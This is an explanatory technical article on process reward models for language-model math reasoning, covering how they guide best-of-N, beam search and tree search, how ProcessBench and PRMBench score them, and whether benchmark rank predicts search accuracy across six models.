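# Does a reward model's benchmark accuracy predict how well it guides test-time search over language model reasoning?

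## How reward models guide search over reasoning steps

In language model reasoning, a reward model takes a problem and a worked solution and returns a score for how good the solution is. These scores are used at test time, when a language model answers questions without further training. The language model proposes several ways to solve a problem, and the scores determine which ones are kept. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution, so its scores can guide the language model while the solution is still incomplete. Guiding the model this way is called search over reasoning steps.

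Someone who builds such a system has to pick a reward model. Several are free to download, and many come with a published score on a benchmark such as ProcessBench, a fixed set of mathematical solutions in which experts have marked the first wrong step. Benchmarking a reward model takes little compute, because it only has to evaluate existing solutions. But *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls evaluation by search "very costly" for complex algorithms. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), a beam search four candidates wide took about a week on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for one subject and one random seed. The test set held 5,975 questions in ten subjects, so that week covered roughly 600 questions. At that rate, comparing six reward models on a single subject would take six weeks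 of processor time, with only one run per model and one language model.

Developers tend to choose a reward model by its benchmark score. This works only if the model that finds errors best on the benchmark also guides search best.

### Policy models, reward models and their labels

*OpenR* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), an open-source framework for this kind of search, describes reasoning as a chain of decisions. At each point, a language model called the policy model takes the problem and the steps so far (the state) and writes the next step (the action). The reward model then scores the result.

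An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a complete solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes this as p = ORM(q, x), the probability that solution x to question q ends in the right answer. Developers can easily make training data by sampling solutions from the policy model and checking their answers against an answer key. A process reward model (PRM) instead scores each step, using the question, the earlier steps and the step itself. Training a PRM requires a label for every step, and developers make these labels in two ways, which give the labels different meanings.

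A correctness label records whether a step is logically valid. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labeled each step positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label covered steps that were technically valid but misleading or a poor idea. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 of these labels on 75,000 solutions.

A value label estimates the chance that the policy model reaches the right answer from a given step. The policy model finishes the solution many times from that step, and the label is the share of attempts that end correctly, so no human has to read the step. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained the PRM in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* on such estimates.

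A small problem shows the difference between correctness labels and value labels. Pens come in packs of three, and each pack costs 2 dollars. Maya buys 12 pens with a 20-dollar note, so she should get 12 dollars in change. One solution might start with "12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs" and another with "one pen costs 2/3 of a dollar". Both steps are valid, so both get a positive correctness label. But suppose the policy model often makes mistakes with fractions, and reaches the right answer seven times in eight from the first step and three times in eight from the second. The value labels are then 0.88 and 0.38. A different policy model would produce different value labels for the same two steps, but the correctness labels would not change. A PRM trained on either kind of label returns a number between 0 and 1, and readers can't tell from the number alone which kind it was trained on.

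### Majority voting and best-of-N

Suppose the policy model writes four complete solutions to the pen problem, and a PRM scores each step. All the scores here are invented.

| Solution | Steps, with PRM scores | Answer | Minimum | Last | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs (0.9); 4 × 2 = 8 dollars (0.8); 20 − 8 = 12 (0.8) | 12 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| B | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs (0.9); 4 × 3 = 12 dollars (0.5); 20 − 12 = 8 (0.9) | 8 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
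| C | 12 pens cost 12 dollars (0.2); 20 − 12 = 8 (0.7) | 8 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| D | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs (0.9); 20 − 4 = 16 (0.3) | 16 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

Majority voting does not use the scores. It returns the most common final answer, which here is 8, a wrong answer that appears twice. It fails in this way whenever the policy model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

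Best-of-N (here N = 4) returns the solution with the highest score. The reward model scores solutions only after the policy model has finished writing them, so it doesn't influence what the policy model writes. An ORM gives each solution a single score. A PRM scores each step, so best-of-N must combine the step scores into one, and in the table the method used changes which solution is selected. Solution A ranks first by minimum, average and product. Solution B ranks first by last-step score, because "20 − 12 = 8" is correct arithmetic, although it relies on an earlier mistake.

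Taking the minimum step score treats a solution as only as good as its weakest step. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which is the probability that every step is correct if one reads the scores as probabilities. The product also penalises length. Eight steps at 0.9 multiply to 0.43, while two steps at 0.7 give 0.49. The average penalises long solutions less, but high scores on other steps can offset a bad one. Taking the last score makes most sense for a PRM trained on value labels, because that score already estimates the chance that everything written so far leads to a correct answer.

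In practice the choice among these four seems to matter less than the table suggests. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, ran best-of-8 on 23 sets of mathematical problems with one policy model and one PRM. Mean accuracy was 72.7% with the last score, 72.2% with the minimum, 72.1% with the average and 72.0% with the product, differences too small to be statistically significant. Summing the scores (67.6%) or taking the maximum (68.8%) did clearly worse, as one would expect, since a sum rewards length and a maximum counts only the best step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found the last score ahead of the product by 0.1 points with one small policy model and 1.0 with another. Snell and colleagues also preferred the last score, but Liu and colleagues point to earlier work in which the best choice depended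 on the PRM.

Weighted best-of-N combines voting and scoring. It adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. With last-step scores, the answer 8 wins with a total of 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6, against 0.8 for the answer 12. With minimum scores, 12 wins with 0.8, against 0.7 for 8.

### Beam search

Beam search uses the reward model before the solutions are complete. As Snell and colleagues describe it, the policy model samples N candidates for the first step, the PRM scores them, and the algorithm keeps the best N/M. The policy model then writes M continuations of each of these, which brings the number of candidates back to N. The scoring and pruning repeat until the solutions are complete or the search reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

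Take N = 4 and M = 2 on the pen problem. The policy model samples these first steps:

- 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs (0.9)
- one pen costs 1.50 dollars (0.7), which divides the wrong way round
- one pen costs 2/3 of a dollar (0.6)
- 12 pens cost 12 dollars (0.2)

The algorithm now uses the scores for the first time, keeping the pack step and the faulty 1.50 step and dropping the valid fraction step. Beam search never returns to a path it has pruned. If the PRM had ranked both valid openings below both faulty ones, every surviving path would have started with an error. Accurate scores later on could then have helped only by favouring a path that happened to correct its error.

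In the second round, the pack step continues as "4 × 2 = 8 dollars" (0.8) or "4 × 3 = 12 dollars" (0.5). The 1.50 step continues as "12 × 1.50 = 18 dollars" (0.6) or "12 + 1.50 = 13.50 dollars" (0.1). The algorithm keeps the candidates scored 0.8 and 0.6. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) points out that this kind of pruning compares sibling steps, which are alternative next steps sampled from the same partial solution, and also compares steps from different lines of reasoning. Here, the 8-dollar and 12-dollar steps are siblings, while the 18-dollar step that the algorithm keeps over the 12-dollar step comes from a different line. A PRM could be good at one of these comparisons and poor at the other.

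In the last round, the surviving paths end in "20 − 8 = 12" (0.8) and "20 − 18 = 2" (0.7), so the search returns the higher-scoring answer, 12. Solution B, which won best-of-N under the last-step rule, was pruned earlier because the PRM gave its second step only 0.5. The same scores therefore led to a wrong answer under one method and a right answer under the other.

Developers also have to choose an aggregation rule for scoring partial solutions. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* ranks candidates by the latest step's score alone. Cinquin and colleagues tried both the latest score and a cumulative one, with nearly identical results (71.8% and 71.9%). An ORM is a poor fit for any version of beam search because it is trained on complete solutions, and beam search requires scoring partial ones.

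The extra decisions also require more computation. Liu and colleagues estimate the number of scorings as beam width times depth, so with four candidates over ten rounds, the reward model scores about 40 partial solutions per problem. In best-of-4 it scores four complete solutions, and some PRMs return all the step scores for a solution in a single pass. Each call takes longer if the reward model writes a critique before giving a score.

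### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) also builds solutions step by step, but it can go back. It keeps every path in a tree and spends more effort on the branches that have done well so far. Each simulation has four phases:

1. Selection: starting at the problem, follow the branches that look most promising, with some allowance for branches that have had few visits.
2. Expansion: the policy model adds one or more new steps at the point reached.
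3. Evaluation: the system puts a number on the new step, often by letting the policy model write the solution to its end and scoring the result.
4. Backing up: the number travels back along the path and updates the running value of every step on it.

Suppose the tree for the pen problem already contains two openings, "12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs" and "one pen costs 1.50 dollars", and the system scores only completed solutions, by their last step. The first simulation goes through the pack opening, adds "4 × 2 = 8 dollars" and reaches the answer 12, with a score of 0.8. The second goes through the 1.50 opening and reaches the answer 2, with a score of 0.7. Both openings now have one visit, so the third simulation returns to the pack opening, which has the higher value. The policy model then adds "4 × 3 = 12 dollars" and reaches the answer 8, with a score of 0.9. The average for the pack opening rises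 to 0.85.

In the fourth simulation, the allowance for neglected branches changes which branch the search picks. One common form of this allowance, which Wang and colleagues use when they build trees of training examples, is a constant times the square root of the total visits so far, divided by one plus the visits to the branch. With the constant set to 1, the pack opening has 0.85 + 0.58 = 1.43 and the 1.50 opening has 0.70 + 0.87 = 1.57, so the search returns to the lower-scoring branch to check it again. The reward scores and visit counts together determine where the policy model writes next. If this branch scores 0.7 once more and the system then returns its best-scoring completed solution, it gives the wrong answer, 8, because that solution has the highest reward score.

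Scoring the new step itself would have avoided that. The search would have backed up 0.5 instead of 0.9 from "4 × 3 = 12 dollars", and the average for the pack opening would have fallen to 0.65, with its better continuation still at 0.8. Both designs are called MCTS. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the variants. Some systems score intermediate steps, some score only completed solutions, and some use a weighted sum of the two. They also differ in whether they back up an average, a sum, a maximum or a minimum. The MCTS of Cinquin and colleagues backs up only the scores of completed solutions, so a PRM that misjudges early steps does little damage there. Such a system can even use an ORM.

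Snell and colleagues tested lookahead search, which changes how beam search scores each step. The policy model generates up to k further steps from a candidate step, and the PRM's score at the end of that continuation is used as the candidate's score. The researchers regard this method as MCTS without the random exploration, which they think matters more for learning a value function than for using an existing one.

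Comparing reward models by their accuracy under MCTS therefore requires knowing which nodes each system scores. Scoring every node tests how well the PRM judges partial solutions, while scoring only complete solutions makes the reward model's task much closer to best-of-N.

### Two questions about a reward model in search

Papers on this subject often conflate two questions that need different experiments. One is whether reward models that score higher on a benchmark also lead to more accurate search. To test this, researchers hold the policy model, search method and problems fixed, vary the reward model, and compare the ranking by search accuracy with the ranking by benchmark score. Liu and colleagues did this with six PRMs.

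The other question is whether search with a high-scoring reward model beats simpler selection by best-of-N or majority voting. To test this, researchers keep the reward model fixed and vary the method. Cinquin and colleagues did this with a single PRM and found that neither beam search (71.9% at best) nor MCTS (71.2%) improved on best-of-8 (72.7%), although both generated considerably more text. Because the experiment used only one reward model, it does not test whether a benchmark ranks reward models correctly.

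Whether a benchmark ranks PRMs correctly is a separate question from whether search beats other methods. A benchmark could order six PRMs perfectly by how well they guide beam search, even if beam search with the best of them did worse than best-of-8. Search could also beat majority voting with all six when the benchmark's order was no better than chance. The comparison between methods also varies with the setting. Snell and colleagues found that beam search did much better than best-of-N when the policy model could generate only a few solutions per problem, but often did worse when it could generate many. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best method depends heavily on the policy model, the PRM and the difficulty of the problems. A gain from beam search with the top-ranked PRM therefore shows only that search helped in that setting. Lower-ranked PRMs must be tested in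 the same search to tell whether the ranking was useful.

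## How step-level benchmarks produce their scores

In papers, the evidence that a PRM is good at finding errors is usually its F1 score on ProcessBench or its PRMScore on PRMBench. Both benchmarks require a right-or-wrong verdict on each step, so evaluators have to convert the PRM's scores into verdicts. The conversion method, the choice of problems, and the formula for the final score all affect which PRM scores highest.

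### ProcessBench and the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four public test sets. Of these, 400 are for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1,000 each are for MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which hold competition problems up to Olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. These models divide their text into steps very differently, so the researchers had one of them, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, redraw the step boundaries before labelling began.

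Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics then looked for the earliest wrong step in each solution, with a reference solution available. Three annotators checked each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. Among the rest, the first three annotators agreed on 96% of the correct GSM8K solutions but only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones, so the labels on hard problems are probably less reliable.

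The annotators marked only the first error because later steps have no clear label. For example, the last step of solution B to the pen problem is correct arithmetic on a wrong number, so it could be labelled correct or incorrect. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by labelling the whole solution so far instead of the single step. Once a partial solution contains an error, every continuation contains it too, so finding the first error is enough to label every partial solution.

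The labels describe the reasoning, regardless of the final answer. Zheng and colleagues picked equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, but the annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions in GSM8K, 18.8% in MATH, 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH. As a result, 759 of the 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions count as flawed.

The score for each test set combines two accuracies. On flawed solutions, the PRM succeeds if the first step it rejects is the one the annotators marked. On correct solutions, it succeeds if it rejects nothing. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

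F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed × accuracy on correct) ÷ (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on correct)

A PRM that scores 40% on flawed solutions and 90% on correct ones gets 2 × 40 × 90 ÷ 130 = 55.4, while one that scores 62% on both gets 62. An ordinary average would rank the first PRM higher, at 65 to 62, because a high score on one type of solution would make up for a low score on the other.

Real models can also rank differently by F1 than by an ordinary average. On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, a PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained, got 48.0% on flawed solutions and 90.1% on correct ones, for an F1 of 62.6. They also tested general language models as critics, prompting them to check solutions step by step. GPT-4o got 54.4% and 76.6%, for an F1 of 63.6. Its F1 is one point higher than the PRM's, although its ordinary average is more than three points lower.

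A PRM gets no credit for a flawed solution if it rejects a step before the first error or rejects no step at all. Low accuracy on flawed solutions can therefore mean either that the PRM rejects too many correct steps or that it accepts too many incorrect ones.

The headline score is the unweighted average of the four F1 scores, so GSM8K counts for a quarter of it despite having 12% of the solutions.

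### Turning step scores into verdicts

To get a verdict from a continuous score, evaluators set a threshold. A step that scores at or above the threshold counts as correct, and the first step below it is the PRM's answer. The four solutions to the pen problem show how much can depend on this choice. Solution A is correct, the first error in C is in step 1, and the first errors in B and D are in step 2. Using the same invented scores as before:

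| Threshold | A (0.9, 0.8, 0.8) | B (0.9, 0.5, 0.9) | C (0.2, 0.7) | D (0.9, 0.3) | Accuracy on flawed | Accuracy on correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | no error | no error (miss) | step 1 | step 2 | 67% | 100% | 80 |
| 0.60 | no error | step 2 | step 1 | step 2 | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| 0.85 | step 2 (false alarm) | step 2 | step 1 | step 2 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The PRM is the same in every row. Four solutions make the swings extreme, of course, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale with thousands. (Beam search has no such threshold, because it only compares scores with one another.)

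Evaluators choose the threshold in different ways. For two Skywork PRMs, which return continuous scores, Zheng and colleagues took the value that gave the best F1 on GSM8K and applied it to all four test sets. To see how much this lowered the scores, they also chose the best value separately for each set. For Skywork-PRM-7B, F1 on OlympiadBench rose from 22.9 to 27.1, mostly because accuracy on correct solutions rose from 31.9% to 48.1%. The threshold chosen on GSM8K's grade-school problems had been too strict for Olympiad problems. Average F1 over all four sets rose less, from 42.1 to 43.9.

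Other evaluations do not tune the threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) fixes it at 0.5. A tuned threshold is fitted to some of the test labels, so if a PRM with a tuned threshold scores slightly higher than one with a fixed threshold, the difference may come from the tuning.

A fixed threshold is especially ill-suited to PRMs trained on value labels. The valid fraction step in the pen problem had a value label of 0.38. A PRM that predicted this value perfectly would still reject the step at a threshold of 0.5, and ProcessBench would count that as a false alarm. Conversely, Zheng and colleagues note that policy models often reach the right answer through a wrong step, so value estimates can be high for wrong steps, particularly on hard problems.

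### PRMBench and its composite score

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to test which kinds of error a PRM can detect. It has 6,216 samples with 83,456 step labels. For most samples, they took correct solutions from the human-labelled PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to contain a particular kind of error. Volunteers checked a tenth of the samples and accepted over 92% of the changes as correct and reasonable. The solutions average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, and the score covers every step, including those after the first error.

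The samples fall into three categories:

- Simplicity: redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- Soundness: false statements, contradictions between steps, rules that don't apply in the domain at hand, and false claims made with great confidence.
- Sensitivity: missing conditions, subtly altered statements that still look right, and a test of whether the PRM accepts several different correct solutions to one problem.

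Simplicity differs from the other categories because redundant steps don't affect correctness, as Song and colleagues note. A PRM that learned only to judge validity therefore wouldn't be expected to mark them down. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best open PRM in their comparison, scores 73.9 on soundness and 54.6 on simplicity. For someone who cares mainly about right answers, the soundness score is likely to be more informative than the overall score.

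The overall score, called PRMScore, is a weighted sum of two F1 scores:

PRMScore = w₁ × F1(wrong steps) + w₂ × F1(correct steps)

F1 for wrong steps is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected steps that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong steps that the PRM rejects). F1 for correct steps is the same calculation for the steps that the PRM accepts. Both differ from ProcessBench's F1. Song and colleagues say they chose the weights to widen the differences between models' scores. Weights of one half each fit their results. With those weights, the published accuracies for six models and the average share of wrong steps reproduce every PRMScore to within a point.

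If the weights are equal, a PRM that accepts every step gets a PRMScore of about 46. About 84% of steps are correct, so its F1 is about 0.92 for correct steps and 0 for wrong ones. On ProcessBench, the same PRM would get 0. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B accepts 95% of correct steps and catches only 13% of wrong ones, and its PRMScore is 54.2. A score in the fifties on PRMBench is therefore much weaker evidence of a PRM's ability than a score in the fifties on ProcessBench.

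### Where the two benchmarks disagree

Several PRMs have scores on both benchmarks. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained PURE-PRM-7B on PRM800K and reported both scores in *Stop Summation*. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) gives a ProcessBench score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The other ProcessBench scores below come from Zheng and colleagues. PRMBench has two columns because the scores on its website's public leaderboard differ from those in the paper for two models.

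| PRM | ProcessBench | PRMBench, paper | PRMBench, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 31.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 61.1 | 31.7 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 65.1 | 36.2 |
| PURE-PRM-7B | 57.5 | 65.3 | not listed |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 68.2 | not listed |

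Skywork-PRM-7B and PURE-PRM-7B are 15 points apart on ProcessBench but practically tied on PRMBench, according to the paper. On PRMBench, the Skywork model trails on soundness and sensitivity but makes up the difference on simplicity, where it leads 59.6 to 52.2. Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained on value labels, beats both RLHFlow models on ProcessBench but loses to both by seven points on PRMBench.

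Cheng and colleagues seem to have listed another model's PRMBench score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K. They report 65.5, but in Song and colleagues' table that score and the three category scores beside it belong to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which has a similar name. The listed score puts Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K in an even closer tie with Skywork-PRM-7B, which scores 65.1 on PRMBench, although their ProcessBench scores are 56.5 and 42.1. The comparison with PURE-PRM-7B shows the same pattern without relying on the doubtful score.

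More worryingly, Song and colleagues report a score of 65.1 for Skywork-PRM-7B in their main results but 36.2 in a separate analysis. The lower score matches the leaderboard. In that analysis, the model accepts only 30.1% of correct steps and catches 79.7% of wrong ones. A threshold set far too high would produce this pattern, and correcting it could explain the 65.1, though this is a guess.

The apparent agreement between the benchmarks depends on this discrepancy. For the seven PRMs in the table, the Spearman correlation between ProcessBench and PRMBench is 0.89 with the paper's scores (95% interval roughly 0.4 to 0.98), but 0.36 with the leaderboard's two Skywork scores (roughly −0.5 to 0.9). Both estimates are imprecise because they use only seven models, and the difference between them comes from two doubtful entries.

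### The leading scores, and benchmarks beyond text mathematics

The best PRM in the original ProcessBench comparison of December 2024 scored 56.5. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was trained on a large amount of step-level data, has since reached 78.3, according to Nikulkov. At least one PRM that writes out a rationale before scoring has done better still, but it uses more computation per step. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still found a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM strongest overall in its comparison, although its own method did better on MATH. PRMs that learn only from final answers score much lower. Nikulkov's best reaches 44.9, which he reports as the state of the art for that kind of training.

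General language models can do better as critics. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench in 2024. On PRMBench, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tied for the highest model score in 2025 with 68.8, followed by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B with 68.2. Human volunteers scored 83.8 on a sample of PRMBench. Current general models would very likely score higher than the ones tested on either benchmark.

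A small lead on either benchmark is weak evidence that one PRM is better. Cheng and colleagues call their 57.5 on ProcessBench state of the art because it exceeds the earlier 56.5. If one treats the 3,400 solutions as a random sample, the margin of error on the 56.5 is about two points either way. Comparing the two PRMs solution by solution would narrow that margin, but the headline scores alone don't show that either one is better.

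Two newer benchmarks go beyond written mathematics. MPBench uses problems that combine text and images, and tests whether a model can detect errors, pick the best of several solutions, and choose steps during a search. AgentProcessBench covers agents that use tools, with human labels on their individual steps. Both are worth considering for systems that work with images or tools, since a score on mathematical text may be a poor guide to performance on those tasks.

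### What a single score hides

Skywork-PRM-7B scores slightly higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K on GSM8K (70.8 against 68.2) but much lower on Omni-MATH (21.0 against 44.3). Their overall averages, 42.1 and 56.5, don't show that the Skywork model is at least as good on grade-school problems. For choosing a PRM for a particular kind of problem, the score on the most similar test set is therefore a better guide than the average.

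The solutions in ProcessBench come from twelve policy models from 2024 and are fairly short, averaging five to nine steps depending on the test set. Zheng and colleagues left the weaker models out of the two Olympiad-level sets, so those sets contain no solutions from models as small as 1.5 billion parameters. They also warn that a PRM trained on one model's value labels may judge another model's steps badly. A PRM could therefore do poorly on these twelve models' solutions and well on those of the policy model it learned from, or the reverse. PRMBench is further removed from practice, since GPT-4o planted most of its errors. PRMs trained on PRM800K may also have seen the original, correct versions of those solutions.

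Looking for the first error works less well when policy models correct themselves partway through a solution, as many current ones do. If a model makes a mistake in step 3 and fixes it in step 5, a PRM that rejects step 3 judges that step correctly but misjudges where the solution is heading. For this reason, Jia and colleagues limit their main analysis to reasoning without self-correction and treat reasoning with self-correction separately.

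Finally, similar F1 scores can come from very different mistakes. On OlympiadBench, Math-Shepherd scores 24.8 and Skywork-PRM-7B 22.9. Both locate the error in fewer than one flawed solution in five, but Math-Shepherd accepts 71.1% of the correct solutions and Skywork-PRM-7B only 31.9%. Filtering solutions with these verdicts would discard under a third of the correct ones with Math-Shepherd and more than two thirds with Skywork-PRM-7B. A reader also can't recover the two accuracies from the F1 score, because the formula treats them alike. Accuracies of 40% on flawed solutions and 90% on correct ones give an F1 of 55.4, and swapping the two accuracies gives the same score.

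## Testing the prediction on six reward models

A small experiment in the survey by Liu and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on whether a benchmark score predicts search accuracy. They listed the scores of six open PRMs on the MATH part of ProcessBench, then used each PRM to guide the same two policy models in best-of-N, MCTS and beam search.

### The experiment and its results

The test problems are MATH500, 500 problems from the MATH test set. One policy model is a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, which its developers had trained by reinforcement learning on scores from Math-Shepherd, one of the six PRMs. The other is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model that is much better at mathematics. Both generated their steps at a temperature of 0.7, so word choice was partly random and a second run would give somewhat different accuracies. Best-of-N chose among eight solutions,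 beam search had a beam size of four, and MCTS had four simulation paths.

The table gives all the results as percentages, with the highest value in each column in bold. The survey lists RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B under its other name, Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral-Data.

| PRM | ProcessBench (MATH) | Best-of-8, Mistral | Best-of-8, Qwen | MCTS, Mistral | MCTS, Qwen | Beam, Mistral | Beam, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
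| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | **77.1** | 48.0 | **82.8** | 51.2 | **82.8** | 49.0 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 66.5 | 44.2 | 81.0 | 49.6 | 82.2 | 47.0 | 81.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47.2 | **49.6** | 80.0 | **54.2** | 81.6 | **53.2** | **82.2** |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 45.9 | 48.0 | 80.6 | 49.6 | 81.8 | 51.0 | 80.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 36.5 | 42.4 | 77.2 | 45.6 | 75.6 | 43.2 | 79.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 23.4 | 40.0 | 79.2 | 41.0 | 77.6 | 41.2 | 79.4 |

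The choice of PRM matters more with Mistral, the weaker policy model, than with Qwen. Under beam search, the best and worst PRMs are 12.0 points apart with Mistral and 2.8 points apart with Qwen. Under MCTS, the gaps are 13.2 and 7.2 points.

The table has no results for majority voting or a single unguided solution, so it doesn't show how much any of the PRMs helped. On average across the six PRMs, MCTS beats best-of-8 by 3.2 points with Mistral, and beam search beats it by 2.1. With Qwen, MCTS gains only 0.1 points and beam search 0.5. Liu and colleagues don't say which nodes their MCTS scored or how they combined step scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the MCTS result comes from the PRMs' scoring of partial solutions.

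### Calculating the rank correlation

Someone who is choosing a PRM needs the benchmark to put the candidates in the right order. It doesn't matter whether ten points on the benchmark are worth one point in search or five. Spearman's correlation measures agreement in order alone. As *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) explains, it is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation applied to ranks instead of raw scores. If there are no ties, it simplifies to:

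ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of PRMs, d is the difference between a PRM's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. For beam search with Mistral:

| PRM | Benchmark rank | Beam search rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
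| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96 ÷ 210 = 0.54. Two of the Mistral columns contain a tie. In those columns, the tied PRMs share the average of their ranks, and ρ comes from the Pearson formula instead of the shortcut, which changes the result by less than 0.01.

The same calculation for all six columns, using the accuracies in the table, gives the values below. Liu and colleagues show their own correlations as a heatmap. The last column shows how many of the 15 pairs of PRMs have the same order in search as on the benchmark.

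| Policy model and method | Spearman correlation (n = 6) | 95% interval | Two-sided p-value | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, best-of-8 | 0.64 | −0.36 to 0.96 | 0.19 | 11 (1 tied) |
| Mistral, MCTS | 0.78 | −0.08 to 0.98 | 0.07 | 12 (1 tied) |
| Mistral, beam search | 0.54 | −0.48 to 0.94 | 0.30 | 11 |
| Qwen, best-of-8 | 0.89 | 0.26 to 0.99 | 0.03 | 13 |
| Qwen, MCTS | 0.89 | 0.26 to 0.99 | 0.03 | 13 |
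| Qwen, beam search | 0.83 | 0.05 to 0.98 | 0.06 | 13 |

All six correlations are positive, and they are higher with Qwen than with Mistral. One difference is that ProcessBench includes solutions written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but none written by a Mistral model.

### How much six models can show

The p-values come from counting orders. Six PRMs can be ranked in 720 orders, which would all be equally likely if benchmark scores were unrelated to search performance. Twelve of them give a correlation of 0.89 or higher and another twelve give −0.89 or lower, so the two-sided p-value for 0.89 is 24 ÷ 720 = 0.03. (XYZ Homework's *Online Statistics Education* does the same calculation for five items.) For a correlation of 0.83, the count is 42 and the p-value is 0.06. Without ties, six items cannot give a correlation between 0.83 and 0.89, so a study of this size needs at least 0.89 to reach the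 usual 5% level. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* gives the same cut-off.

Only two of the six correlations, both with Qwen, are significant at the 5% level. Even these are weaker evidence than they look, because testing six correlations makes it more likely that at least one will reach that level by chance. A standard correction divides the 5% threshold by six, and with six PRMs, only a perfect match between the two rankings would then pass. The six results also share the same PRMs and problems, so they are not independent.

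The intervals are wide, as expected. The one for beam search with Mistral runs from a moderate negative correlation to a nearly perfect positive one. The intervals use an approximation that is rough for so few models, which is why the one for beam search with Qwen just excludes zero even though its p-value is above 5%. According to the University of York table, a correlation of 0.54 would need 14 PRMs to be significant at the 5% level.

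A single problem can also change this kind of correlation. Under beam search with Qwen, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B leads Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K by 0.2 points, or one problem out of 500. Swapping their ranks would lower the correlation from 0.83 to 0.77. Under MCTS with Qwen, the two Skywork models are also one problem apart, and swapping them would raise the correlation from 0.89 to 0.94.

### Comparing only the stronger PRMs

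Much of the agreement comes from the two weakest PRMs. Math-Shepherd and the RLHFlow model have the lowest benchmark scores and take the bottom two places in all six columns. As a result, the eight of 15 pairs that compare one of these two with one of the other four match the benchmark's order in every column.

Identifying the two weak PRMs is enough by itself to produce a respectable correlation. A ranking that placed them below the other four but ordered each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.69 with the true order. The benchmark's correlations with Mistral are lower, at 0.54 for beam search and 0.64 for best-of-8.

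A developer would probably have ruled out the two weak PRMs anyway, so the harder test is whether the benchmark can order the other four:

| Method | Mistral (n = 4) | Qwen (n = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | −0.32 | 0.80 |
| MCTS | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Beam search | −0.60 | 0.40 |

With Mistral, the benchmark's ranking of these four reward models is of little use, and for beam search it is closer to reversed. Both Skywork models beat both Qwen2.5-Math models in that search, although they score at least 19 points lower on the benchmark. With Qwen, the ranking still predicts performance fairly well.

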